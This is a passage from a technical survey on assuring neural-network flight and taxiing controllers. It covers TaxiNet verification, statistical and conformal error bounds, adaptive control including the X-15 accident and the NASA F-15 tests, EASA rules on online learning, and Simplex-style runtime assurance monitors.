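where *p* is the estimated distance in metres, *θ* the estimated angle and *φ* the steering angle, both in degrees. Suppose that for some cell the generator can produce images that the network reads as anything from 2 to 4 m to one side, always with an angle of zero. The steering angle then lies between −3.0 and −1.5 degrees. From this range and the equations of motion, the analysis works out every cell the aircraft could reach next.

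Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards, probably because it has no room to turn. For initial headings within 10 degrees of the centreline, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and then stopped changing, which makes that region an invariant.

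The proof does not cover images the generator cannot produce. All 10,000 training images came from a 200 m stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. After a first round of verification, they also limited both latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images when either was close to −1 or 1. This removed 36% of the possible combinations.

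To test how well the generator covers real inputs, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. The test showed that a version they rejected left out large parts of the centreline markings. But a small distance does not guarantee that the controller responds to both images in the same way, since neural networks can respond very differently to nearly identical inputs. The test also used images the generator had trained on. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a more relevant test, which compares the positions that the perception network estimates from real and generated images, using images held back from training.

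The other limitation is size. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) points out that Katz and colleagues had to shrink 200 by 360 colour images to 8 by 16 greyscale and replace their original generator with a simpler network that imitated it. *Stochastic World Models* measures the quality of its images for both taxiing and a car's emergency braking, but verifies only braking, which it describes as the benchmark that remains open.

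### Measured error rates in place of the camera

An analyst who knows how often the network makes each kind of mistake can leave out the images altogether. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for the full-size TaxiNet, a network of 24 layers. They divided the distance into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and the angle into three, which makes 15 states. From 11,108 labelled images, they then estimated the probability that the network reads a state *s* as *ŝ*:

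$$\alpha(s, \hat{s}) = \frac{\text{images of } s \text{ that the network read as } \hat{s}}{\text{all images of } s}$$

The network predicted the correct distance band for 62.4% of the images and the correct angle band for 70.0%. Its accuracy on distance varied greatly with the aircraft's position.

| True position | Images | Correct band |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% |
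| Centre | 4,084 | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues put these probabilities into a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. They added simple rules for the controller and the aircraft, then used a program to calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn by more than 35 degrees.

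Part of this calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. Errors in the estimates make the controller turn right 27% of the time, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the centreline and pointing right. From there, the controller turns right again 3.7% of the time, which breaks the 35-degree limit. The chance of breaking the limit within two decisions is therefore about 1%. Nearly all of it comes from the network mistaking right for left. Of 1,972 images in which the aircraft pointed right, the network classified 211 as pointing left.

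Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a guard that rejects an image when the activity inside the network resembles the activity during earlier mistakes. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and on those the accuracy rose to 65.8% for distance and 76% for angle. With these error rates, the 1% chance falls to about 0.4%. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. This would happen about once in 30 million attempts if the pictures were independent, but ten pictures taken in quick succession would all contain the same shadow, so it could happen much more often.

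The size of the network doesn't limit this method, because the model contains only the network's error rates. But the model is coarse. A single wrong turn moves the aircraft by a whole band, so the 1% describes the model and is not a forecast for a real aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the 11,108 images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and that the images in service come from that same distribution. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) weakens this assumption by analysing different conditions separately, using the same 15 states.

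### What the network has to get right

Largely the same team, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, then asked which estimates would keep the aircraft safe. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues modelled only the controller and the aircraft. They assumed nothing about the camera or the network, so the estimates could be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm then found every sequence of estimates that cannot lead to an unsafe state. This set is called the *weakest assumption* because it rules out no more than safety requires.

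In their smallest version, with three bands each for distance and angle, suppose the aircraft is right of the centreline and pointing right. It must turn left, and three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do so:

- right of the centreline and pointing right, which is correct
- right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead
- on the centreline and pointing right

Some errors in the network's estimate of the distance or the angle therefore don't cause an accident. If the two errors are independent, the paper's error rates imply that in this state the network gives the fully correct estimate 31% of the time and one of the three safe estimates 74% of the time. The 26% rate of unsafe estimates is still far too high, but 74% is a better measure of safety here than 31%.

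The assumption has far fewer states than the model it comes from. A model with 99 states produced an assumption with 7. With 101 distance bands, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. The number of pixels and neurons does not affect these figures.

If the real camera and network satisfy the assumption, the system is safe in the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy it, for the same reasons that made the original problem hard. They suggest checking the assumption at runtime instead, with a monitor that would stop the aircraft before an unsafe sequence of estimates could do harm. The monitor would stop the aircraft fairly often. As runs get longer, the chance of at least one violation approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

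### Error bounds from samples

If nobody can prove that the network meets a requirement, a sample of images can at least limit how often it fails. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the *generalisation error* of a network *N* as the probability that it is wrong about an input it meets in service:

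$$G_N = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\}\; O(x)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the right answer, the indicator **1** equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 otherwise, and *O*(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x*. This error has three parts. One comes from imperfect training and another from the limits of the chosen type of network, and engineers can reduce both. The third is the *Bayes error*, which no network can avoid because the input does not determine the answer. If fog hides the runway markings, for example, the same grey image can come from several aircraft positions.

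Nobody can compute the sum for images, but a test set gives an estimate. If engineers test a finished network on *n* independent images, Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 11,108 images and *δ* = 0.05, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. Adding this to TaxiNet's 30.0% error rate for the angle band gives an upper bound of 31.2%.

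Demonstrating a very low error rate takes much more data. If a network makes no mistakes on *n* images, its error rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For example, TaxiNet never classified a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right in 2,101 images, so that mistake could still occur up to 0.14% of the time. Showing that an error happens less than once in a million images would take about three million independent images with no errors.

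A *generalisation bound* is a limit on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) quotes a certification objective for developers to provide such a bound. It also quotes the comment that bounds from learning theory are often too loose for large networks without unreasonable amounts of data. For a system like ACAS Xu with rounded inputs, engineers can avoid this problem by comparing the network's output with the right answer for every input.

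### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each estimate, and it works for any network. Engineers collect *n* labelled images that played no part in training and calculate the error on each, such as the difference in metres between the estimated and the true distance. They sort the errors by size and take as their margin *q* the one with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

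where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image with true distance *Y* and estimate *Ŷ*, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(|Y - \hat{Y}| \le q\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose that *n* is 19 and *α* is 0.05. Then *k* is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the margin is the largest of the 19 errors. If that error is 2.4 m and the network estimates that the aircraft is 1 m to the right of the centreline, the interval runs from 1.4 m to the left to 3.4 m to the right. The guarantee holds because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. This is true for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the 20 images are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable.

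The 95% is a probability over drawing both the 19 images and the new one. About one in seven sets of 19 images gives a margin that covers less than 90% of new images. Coverage varies less with larger sets. The 95% is also an average over positions, so the intervals could be right 99% of the time near the centreline and much less often at the edge.

The 95% guarantee also does not apply to a whole journey. If 30 intervals each held independently with probability 95%, all of them would hold only 21% of the time. To be 95% sure that all 30 hold, engineers could limit each interval's failure probability to 0.05/30, which requires at least 599 calibration images instead of 19.

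Researchers have begun using the method where proofs are infeasible. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies it to a taxiing network that must recognise 15 states, and uses the results to shield the system from unsafe actions. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) add a conformal mode to the NNV verification tool for problems where deterministic verification is intractable. It is therefore important to check whether a tool's guarantee is deterministic or conformal.

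### When the samples stop being representative

A distribution shift can invalidate the 95% coverage even if the network doesn't change. If 10% of the calibration images contain the aircraft's shadow, and the error exceeds the margin on half of those images but on none of the others, coverage is 95%. On a sunny afternoon when every image contains the shadow, coverage falls to 50%.

Feedback can shift the distribution of images even when the weather stays the same. Suppose a pilot collects the calibration images while driving close to the centreline, where TaxiNet finds the right distance band 84% of the time, and then the network takes over the steering. One bad estimate moves the aircraft to the side, where another is more likely because the network is less accurate there. At the far left, it finds the right band only 25% of the time. The network's steering has changed which images it receives,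 so they are no longer exchangeable with the pilot's. Successive images also resemble each other, so errors tend to come in runs instead of averaging out.

Engineers can partly solve this by treating a complete run as one sample. They let the network steer, record the largest error in each run, and apply the same formula to those errors. If the starting conditions of the runs are exchangeable, the margin has a 95% probability of covering every moment of a new run. However, if engineers then use the margin to make the controller more cautious, they change the runs again and need new data. The method also assumes that future runways and weather will resemble those in the recorded runs. Li and colleagues seldom found this kind of perception assumption in published safety guarantees.

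### A guarantee in two steps

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no existing method gives the provable guarantee that a safety-critical system needs. According to them, constraint solvers give exact answers only for small networks, and methods that compute bounds handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons. Sampling methods handle larger networks, but they estimate robustness around chosen inputs. Test coverage correlates only weakly with defects. Testing with realistic generated images finds more relevant faults but cannot show that none remain.

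The point about size is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because competition tools have since verified properties of the much larger VGG16, though only for small changes to particular images. Bensalem and colleagues also note that assessors can sometimes treat a conventional program as "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults, but failures of neural networks are too easy to find for anyone to believe this of them.

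They propose settling for a statistical guarantee, in two steps. Engineers first analyse the whole system, including how its parts affect each other, and then analyse the learned component by itself. The second step aims to show, with confidence above 1 − *δ*, that the component's failure rate in service is at most *ε*, which is the kind of double probability that Li and colleagues recommend.

Bensalem and colleagues do not expect a network to achieve this alone, so they pair it with a monitor. The monitor groups recorded inputs into boxes according to the features the network extracts from them, and marks each box as reliable or unreliable. It then accepts new inputs that fall in reliable boxes and rejects those that fall in unreliable ones. This approach requires a statistical bound on the error rate inside each box and another on how often new inputs fall outside all the boxes. Bensalem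 and colleagues leave combining these bounds to future work.

Engineers can crudely combine the results for separate boxes by adding up the risks. If there are 100 reliable boxes and the engineers want 95% confidence in all of them at once, each box may use a *δ* of 0.0005. To show an error rate below 1%, each box then needs about 760 new images with no mistakes, or 76,000 in total. Collecting that many is feasible, but 1% per image is a weak guarantee for a system that reads several images a second, and showing a rate below one in a million would take 760 million images in total.

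The two studies by Păsăreanu's team resemble the two steps. The weakest assumption translates the safety of the whole system into a requirement on the network's estimates, and the error rates measure how often the network meets it. To complete the argument, engineers also need to know whether failures occur together. For example, fog can obscure the camera's view while moisture makes the runway slippery. Bensalem and colleagues note that a single average error rate for the component is enough only if its failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere. Otherwise, the analysis must consider the error for each input.

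### Specification or size

Goodloe argues that the biggest obstacle to assuring learned systems is the lack of *actionable specifications*, requirements precise enough for engineers to refine into code and tests. He gives the example of a classifier for pictures of birds, where nobody can specify what makes a picture show a hummingbird. He considers scale a lesser problem.

TaxiNet is a useful test of this claim because it has half of a specification. Goodloe describes a specification as two conditions: if *ψ* holds when a program starts, *φ* must hold when it finishes. For TaxiNet, *φ* is easy to write because the aircraft's distance from a painted line can be measured. The network's estimate must be within some tolerance of that distance, and the weakest assumption shows which errors are tolerable. TaxiNet lacks *ψ*, which should state the images for which the estimate must be within that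 tolerance.

The work of Sydney Katz and colleagues separates the problems of specification and size fairly well. They reduced the image to 128 pixels and used a controller small enough for a verification tool, but they still could not state what they wanted to prove until they had a generator to define the images. Size then limited how complex the images and the generator could be. So Goodloe's order is right for this system, although solving the specification problem would not make the full-size TaxiNet easy to verify.

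The same gap affects which properties researchers verify. A common one is local robustness, which requires that small changes to a given image leave the network's answer unchanged. Goodloe attributes its popularity partly to the shortage of other actionable specifications. Local robustness can be specified without *ψ* because it starts from an existing image. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one benchmark uses 200 random images from a standard test set, and another checks the robustness of a simplified object detector on 52-by-52-pixel images. A tool could pass every such test without showing how the network handles a runway in lighting that none of the images contains.

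Goodloe suggests that where engineers cannot specify the learned component, they may be able to specify safe operation through the other parts of the system, as the NASA study later did for TaxiNet. He also hopes that topology, the mathematics of shape, can extract invariants from large data sets that could serve as specifications, though he describes this as basic research. Like Katz's generator, such specifications would leave out the runway intersection if nobody had photographed it.

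## Flight controllers that keep learning in the air

TaxiNet's parameters stayed fixed, so the network did not change after researchers measured its error rate. Some flight controllers change their own parameters during a flight, and engineers wanted this long before neural networks were practical. Hovakimyan's slides on adaptive control trace the idea to autopilots of the early 1950s, which had to work over a wide range of altitudes and speeds. A controller multiplies an error by a number called the *gain* to get its correction. No single gain suited every condition, because the same movement of a control surface has far more effect in dense air than in thin air.

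One solution is gain scheduling, in which engineers choose a gain for each combination of speed and altitude in advance and store the values in a table. The gain changes in flight but adds no state, because the current speed and altitude determine it. An *adaptive* controller instead adjusts the gain according to how the aircraft has been responding, so it may cope with changes that no table lists, such as a damaged wing. But its gain is a state variable, because it depends on the history of the flight and nobody can predict the controller's next action without knowing the gain's current value.

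A flight controller that keeps adjusting a network with 1,000 weights adds 1,000 dimensions to the state space. At 100 intervals per dimension, this multiplies the number of grid cells by 10²⁰⁰⁰. Even without a grid, a test result applies only to the weights the controller had during the test, and it will have different weights a month later.

### One deviation and one gain

A system with a single gain shows what engineers can still prove. Let *x* be an aircraft's deviation from the attitude the pilot wants, *x′* its rate of change and *u* the controller's correction:

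$$x' = a\,x + u, \qquad u = -k\,x, \qquad k' = g\,x^2$$

If *a* is positive, the deviation grows without control. Engineers don't know *a*, so the controller starts with some gain *k* and raises it as long as there is a deviation. The positive constant *g* sets how fast *k* rises. Since *x′* = (*a* − *k*)*x*, the deviation shrinks once *k* exceeds *a*.

A Lyapunov function proves that this always happens. Choose any positive number *m*, let *k*\* = *a* + *m*, and define

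$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g}$$

Its rate of change is

$$V' = x\,x' + \frac{(k-k^*)\,k'}{g} = (a-k)\,x^2 + (k-a-m)\,x^2 = -m\,x^2$$

The unknown *a* cancels out. *V* never increases, so neither *x* nor *k* can grow without limit. *V* also can't fall below zero, so the total of *x*² over all time is finite. A finite total would still allow ever briefer spikes in *x*, but Barbalat's lemma rules them out here, so *x* converges to zero. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a set of lecture notes by a Boeing engineer, covers the same tools.

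Setting *m* to zero gives the exact path. *V* is then constant, so *x*² + (*k* − *a*)²/*g* never changes, and the system moves along an ellipse until *x* reaches zero. The table shows four cases in which *k* starts at zero.

| *a* | *g* | Starting deviation | Largest deviation | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
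| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 2.41 |

The controller never identifies *a*. The gain keeps whatever value it has when the deviation vanishes, so the first two rows show different final gains for the same aircraft.

Convergence also does not guarantee safety. In the first row, the deviation grows tenfold before it shrinks. If the aircraft can tolerate a deviation of 1.5, it is safe in the first row and unsafe in the third, although the convergence proof covers both. The ellipse is an invariant, but engineers can use it to prove safety only if they have an upper limit on *a*. The last row shows that faster adaptation makes the peak deviation much smaller, so a large *g* is tempting.

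### A steady push

Adding a constant disturbance *d*, such as the effect of a slightly bent control surface, changes the equation to *x′* = (*a* − *k*)*x* + *d*. The rate of change of *V* becomes −*mx*² + *dx*, which is positive whenever *x* lies between zero and *d*/*m*. The proof no longer works, and the gain grows without limit.

At any fixed gain above *a*, the deviation would settle at *d*/(*k* − *a*) instead of zero. The controller responds to that remaining deviation by raising the gain, which makes the deviation smaller but never removes it. Putting this value into the adaptation rule gives

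$$k' \approx \frac{g\,d^2}{(k-a)^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k - a \approx (3\,g\,d^2\,t)^{1/3}$$

With *g* and *d* both equal to 1, the gain exceeds *a* by about 14 after 1,000 seconds and by about 29 after 8,000. Meanwhile, the deviation keeps falling, reaching 0.07 after 1,000 seconds, so the controller would seem to a pilot to be improving.

A high gain is harmless in this model but can make a real aircraft unstable, because real aircraft have delays. Suppose that *a* is 1 and each correction takes effect a tenth of a second late. At a modest gain the delay hardly matters. At a high gain the controller corrects so strongly that the deviation has changed sign by the time the correction arrives, and the correction then pushes it further the wrong way. The system becomes unstable when *k* passes about 15.1, which takes around 15 minutes, so a ten-minute test flight would have shown only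 improvement. Once the system is unstable, the growing oscillation increases *x*², which raises the gain even faster.

In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues found this kind of failure in several adaptive controllers that had stability proofs. They simulated the controllers on systems that included fast dynamics modellers usually leave out. Certain rapidly varying commands, or disturbances as simple as a constant offset, could raise the gain until it excited the omitted dynamics and the system became unstable.

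Engineers have several standard repairs. The table applies three of them to the same example, with *a*, *g* and *d* all equal to 1.

| Repair | Final gain | Remaining deviation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone: stop adapting while the deviation is 0.1 or less | 11 | 0.10 | If *d* doubles, the final gain rises to 21, past the limit set by the delay |
| Leakage: subtract 0.01*k* from *k′*, so the gain slowly decays | 5.3 | 0.23 | A deviation of 0.10 remains even without a disturbance |
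| Cap: never let the gain exceed 10 | 10 | 0.11 | The controller cannot stabilise an aircraft whose *a* is above 10 |

Each repair gives up exact convergence. To set the dead zone and the cap, engineers also need to know limits on *d* or *a*, knowledge that adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary. With leakage, they must choose a decay rate that suits disturbances they haven't seen. The cap does make analysis easier, because it confines the extra state variable to a known interval.

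Guarantees for more realistic adaptive controllers also have conditions. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky combine scheduled gains with an adaptive part and show that all solutions stay bounded if the commands vary slowly enough. They tested the result in simulations of a high-performance aircraft. In an emergency, a pilot may well move the controls too quickly for the guarantee to apply, and even bounded motion can be large enough to break an aircraft.

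### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that first flew in 1959. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. The MH-96 adjusted only a few gains by a fixed rule, raising them until it detected the beginnings of an oscillation and then lowering them. It was designed to keep the gains close to the edge of instability because high gains gave the pilot a quick and consistent response. It was not machine learning, since it used no training data or network.

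On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 went out of control at 230,000 feet (70 km) and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA analysis. The accelerations incapacitated the pilot, Michael Adams, who died. The adaptive system was only part of the cause. An electrical disturbance had degraded the controls earlier in the flight, and Adams probably misread an instrument and turned the aircraft sideways to its direction of flight, and it went into a spin.

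By the usual account, the adaptive system failed after the aircraft came out of the spin. The control surfaces became more effective as the aircraft fell into denser air, so the system should have lowered its gains. Instead, the aircraft began a pitching oscillation that kept the surfaces moving at their maximum rate, and the gains stayed too high. The aircraft then broke up.

The X-15-3 was lost on its 65th flight. The 64 earlier flights without a loss were weak evidence of safety, since by the rule for error-free samples they are compatible with a loss in about one flight in 21. They were even weaker evidence for an adaptive system, because the aircraft and its gains may not have been in the same combination of states on any of those flights.

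Much later, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the conditions of the accident. They used a detailed model of the MH-96 and a nonlinear model of the aircraft that let it move and rotate in all directions. They then designed a replacement that they describe as provably correct, using stability theory that had not existed in the 1960s. The same team re-examined the case in a 2010 journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, with a new generation of hypersonic vehicles in mind.

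Their work makes it plausible that a modern adaptive controller would have kept the aircraft under control. But they designed theirs knowing how the original had failed, and its proof, like the braking proof, applies to a model. The MH-96's engineers had also considered oscillation and had based the whole adaptation rule on detecting it, but they apparently did not anticipate an oscillation in which the control surfaces were already moving at their maximum rate.

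### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA later flew an adaptive controller that did use neural networks, on a heavily modified F-15 fighter with an extra pair of small wings, called canards, near the nose. The goal was to keep a damaged aircraft controllable.

The controller had three main parts. A reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond to the pilot's commands. Dynamic inversion used a model of the aircraft to work out which surface movements would produce that response. If damage halved the effect of a surface, for instance, the inversion would command only half the movement needed. The neural networks learned a correction from the difference between the reference model's response and the aircraft's actual response.

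*The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* calls the second-generation design "direct adaptive" because it reduces this difference without trying to identify the cause or estimate any parameters of the aircraft. The gain *k* in the small example worked the same way. The controller can therefore respond quickly to a failure that nobody has diagnosed, but engineers can't read the weights afterwards as a description of the damage.

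The project relied on several safeguards. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* reports that the primary flight control software, which ran the conventional mode, was separate from the research software, which ran the enhanced mode. The pilot could therefore fly without the networks. The aircraft needed this fallback anyway because the research computer had no redundant copy. A NASA fact sheet describes a plan to test the software on a ground bench, then fly only in a limited range of conditions, with simulated failures. Engineers simulated the failures by using software to hold a control surface still or make the aircraft less stable.

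*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a test in which one of the two stabilators, the movable surfaces at the tail, stayed frozen. When the pilot pulled the nose up, only the other stabilator moved, which also made the aircraft roll. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, a task that demands precise control, with the adaptation switched on and then off. The adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but pilots also encountered a tendency to oscillate in roll, in which their own corrections arrived late and added to the motion.

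The networks helped with the failure but introduced a new problem. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, took the earlier flights as evidence of potential for better performance, then improved the method and compared several versions of it. These tests show that networks can usefully learn during a flight. They provide little evidence about the probability of a failure, because there were few flights, trained test pilots flew them, and the engineers had chosen the failures in advance. Nobody could have tested all the weights that the networks might reach.

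### Rules that require frozen components

Aviation regulators have so far dealt with this problem by excluding online learning. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers are expected to train offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes. They must also monitor the system in service for any decline in performance.

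The law is less settled than the statement suggests. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone rules, the proposed specifications exclude online learning from their scope, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. This exclusion differs from a ban, but the result for a manufacturer is much the same, because a system outside the scope has no route to approval under these specifications.

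EASA has also widened its guidance, which is separate from the proposed rules. In March 2024 it published the second issue of its concept paper on AI, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It released a draft third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). A controller built with reinforcement learning does not necessarily learn in flight, because a developer can train it in a simulator, freeze it, and install it like any other software.

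The industry's own draft standard takes a similar approach. SAE International, which writes engineering standards, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are jointly drafting it as ARP6983 and ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their slide presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, limits the first issue of the standard to "non-adaptive ML in supervised mode". Supervised learning means training on examples with known answers. Allowing only supervised offline learning is meant to limit risk by preventing online learning. Once deployed, a model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, a classification that makes little sense for a model whose parameters change every second.

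The first issue of the standard also covers systems only up to development assurance level C. These levels reflect the consequences of a failure, from A for catastrophic to E for none, and a primary flight control system normally needs level A. Neither freezing the F-15's networks nor a better proof would therefore have brought them within the standard. The training method for the networks that reproduce the ACAS Xu table would qualify, because they learned from known answers, but reinforcement learning would not.

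The schedule for ED-324 has slipped. In August 2025 the working group was dealing with about 1,800 comments on its draft and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group's public page, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, and what the standard would need to cover it, has a target of 30 June 2027.

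### Does freezing only postpone the change?

A developer could object that freezing a network doesn't stop the controller from changing over the years. Runways get new markings, sensors age, and engineers discover defects, so they retrain the network and install a new version. Over ten years the aircraft flies with a series of controllers, and evidence about the first may be of little use in assessing the last. EASA (2026) seems to accept part of this objection. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and includes configuration control among its requirements. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) likewise proposes a method for continuous safety assurance throughout a system's life.

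TaxiNet shows why a new version needs new evidence. Extra training on images of the runway intersection made one version worse overall, but an engineer who had tested it only on those images might have installed it.

The amount of work needed to produce new evidence depends on the kind of evidence. For the ACAS Xu networks, developers can run the same 186 questions on each new version without writing new requirements. Within the competition's time limit, this would take at most six hours. For a camera system, the evidence may consist of millions of test images. Engineers can reuse these images to test several versions, but only with care. If they use the results for one version to design the next, the images are no longer independent of the network, and the engineers need a new set.

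Some evidence can remain valid after an update. Suppose engineers have proved that a network's steering command always stays at least 0.5 degrees inside a limit. If they can also prove that the updated network's command never differs from the original's by more than 0.3 degrees, the new command will stay inside the limit too. The next update must also stay within 0.5 degrees of the original, because two changes of 0.3 degrees could add up to 0.6. This method needs a defined set of inputs, so it suits ACAS Xu better than a network that processes camera images.

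Freezing a controller does not complete its safety assurance, as the objection says, but it gives engineers a fixed version to assess. They can test it for a month, and the same controller will then fly. After an accident, investigators can run the exact version that was on board. Evidence about a frozen version also applies to every aircraft that uses it, whereas controllers that keep learning in flight would gradually become different from one another. Car makers face the same question of evidence more often, because they send software updates to whole fleets.

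Updates can't replace adaptation within a single flight, because a pilot whose stabilator jams needs help within seconds. A manufacturer could train a network on many simulated failures and then freeze it, but its performance would depend on which failures were simulated, as gain scheduling depends on its table. Otherwise, the aircraft needs some way to switch from a controller that is performing poorly to a simpler one that engineers have verified.

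A recurrent network with "frozen" parameters can also adapt in flight, because training can teach it to use the numbers it carries forward to adjust to a changed aircraft. In the one-variable example, the rule *k′* = *gx*² is likewise fixed, and only *k* changes. The mathematics, including the drift, is the same whether an engineer calls *k* a parameter or a memory. A rule against online learning would probably allow the recurrent network, so its assessors would still have to ask how many numbers it carries forward, whether anything limits them, and what happens to them after hours of a steady push.

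## Untrusted flight controllers behind a fixed safety monitor

Engineers can keep a system safe without analysing its learned part, provided that something simpler can always take over in time. For runtime assurance they need three things:

- a *backup controller* simple enough to verify
- a *recoverable set* of states from which the backup always keeps the system out of danger
- a *monitor* that determines at each reading which controller acts

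The monitor switches to the backup whenever an action available to the untrusted controller could take the system out of the recoverable set before the next reading. The safety proof then has two cases, like the thermostat's. If the untrusted controller acts, the system will still be in the set at the next reading. If the backup acts, the system stays in the set because engineers chose the set to have that property. Membership in the recoverable set is therefore an invariant.

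The braking rule already has this form. The recoverable set contains the states with a positive margin, the backup is the brakes, and the monitor tests whether the gap is long enough. The terms with *A* and *e* in that test allow for full acceleration until the next reading, which is the worst any controller can do. So the proof holds whether an engineer's formula, a neural network or a random number generator picks the acceleration. It also holds for a network that keeps learning, because the invariant limits only the gap and the speed, not the weights.

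*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a less cautious monitor, which checks the action the controller has actually requested. At 30 m/s, the braking rule requires braking unless the gap is more than 79.0 m. If the network requests coasting, the vehicle will cover 3 m before the next reading and then need 75 m to stop, so the less cautious monitor allows coasting at any gap above 78.0 m.

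For systems with more variables, engineers often can't find a formula for the recoverable set, but the monitor can instead test one state at a time by simulation. It predicts the state that the requested action leads to and simulates the backup controller from there. It allows the action if the simulated system stays out of danger and ends in a condition known to be safe, such as standing still for a car or circling for an aeroplane. Engineers don't have to describe the whole set, but the monitor now depends on an accurate forecast, and forecasts get worse as the recovery gets longer.

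### The Simplex design

In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex algorithm used in Reluplex), the monitor switches completely from one controller to the other. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while the systems were running. Learned controllers came later but can fill the same role as those new controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the design only limits their authority and does not make them easier to verify.

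Developers can change the untrusted controller as often as they like without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people submit code over the internet to control its robots. The staff don't verify the code, but a filter adjusts its commands just enough to stop the robots from hitting each other.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269-17, a standard for this approach in unmanned aircraft. According to Collins Aerospace, the aim was for the US regulator to accept monitors built to the standard, so that a manufacturer could keep improving the complex function without recertifying the vehicle. A second version also allows filters that adjust a command instead of switching controllers.

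A monitor can't enforce every kind of requirement. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) restricts its monitor to safety properties, which are requirements that, if broken, are irreparably broken after some finite time. "The aircraft eventually reaches the airfield" is not a safety property, because the aircraft might still arrive however long it has been flying. Guaranteeing arrival would require a verified controller that can complete the mission, which would leave little need for the untrusted one.

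Abate and colleagues also let the untrusted controller leave the region where the backup is known to work, if it first supplies a plan for returning. At every step, the monitor simulates the latest plan. If the plan ends inside the region, the monitor stores it and applies its first action. If the plan fails the check, the system follows the rest of the stored plan back to the region, and the backup takes over permanently. Even an untrusted network can propose the recovery because the monitor checks the plan before relying on it.

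### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

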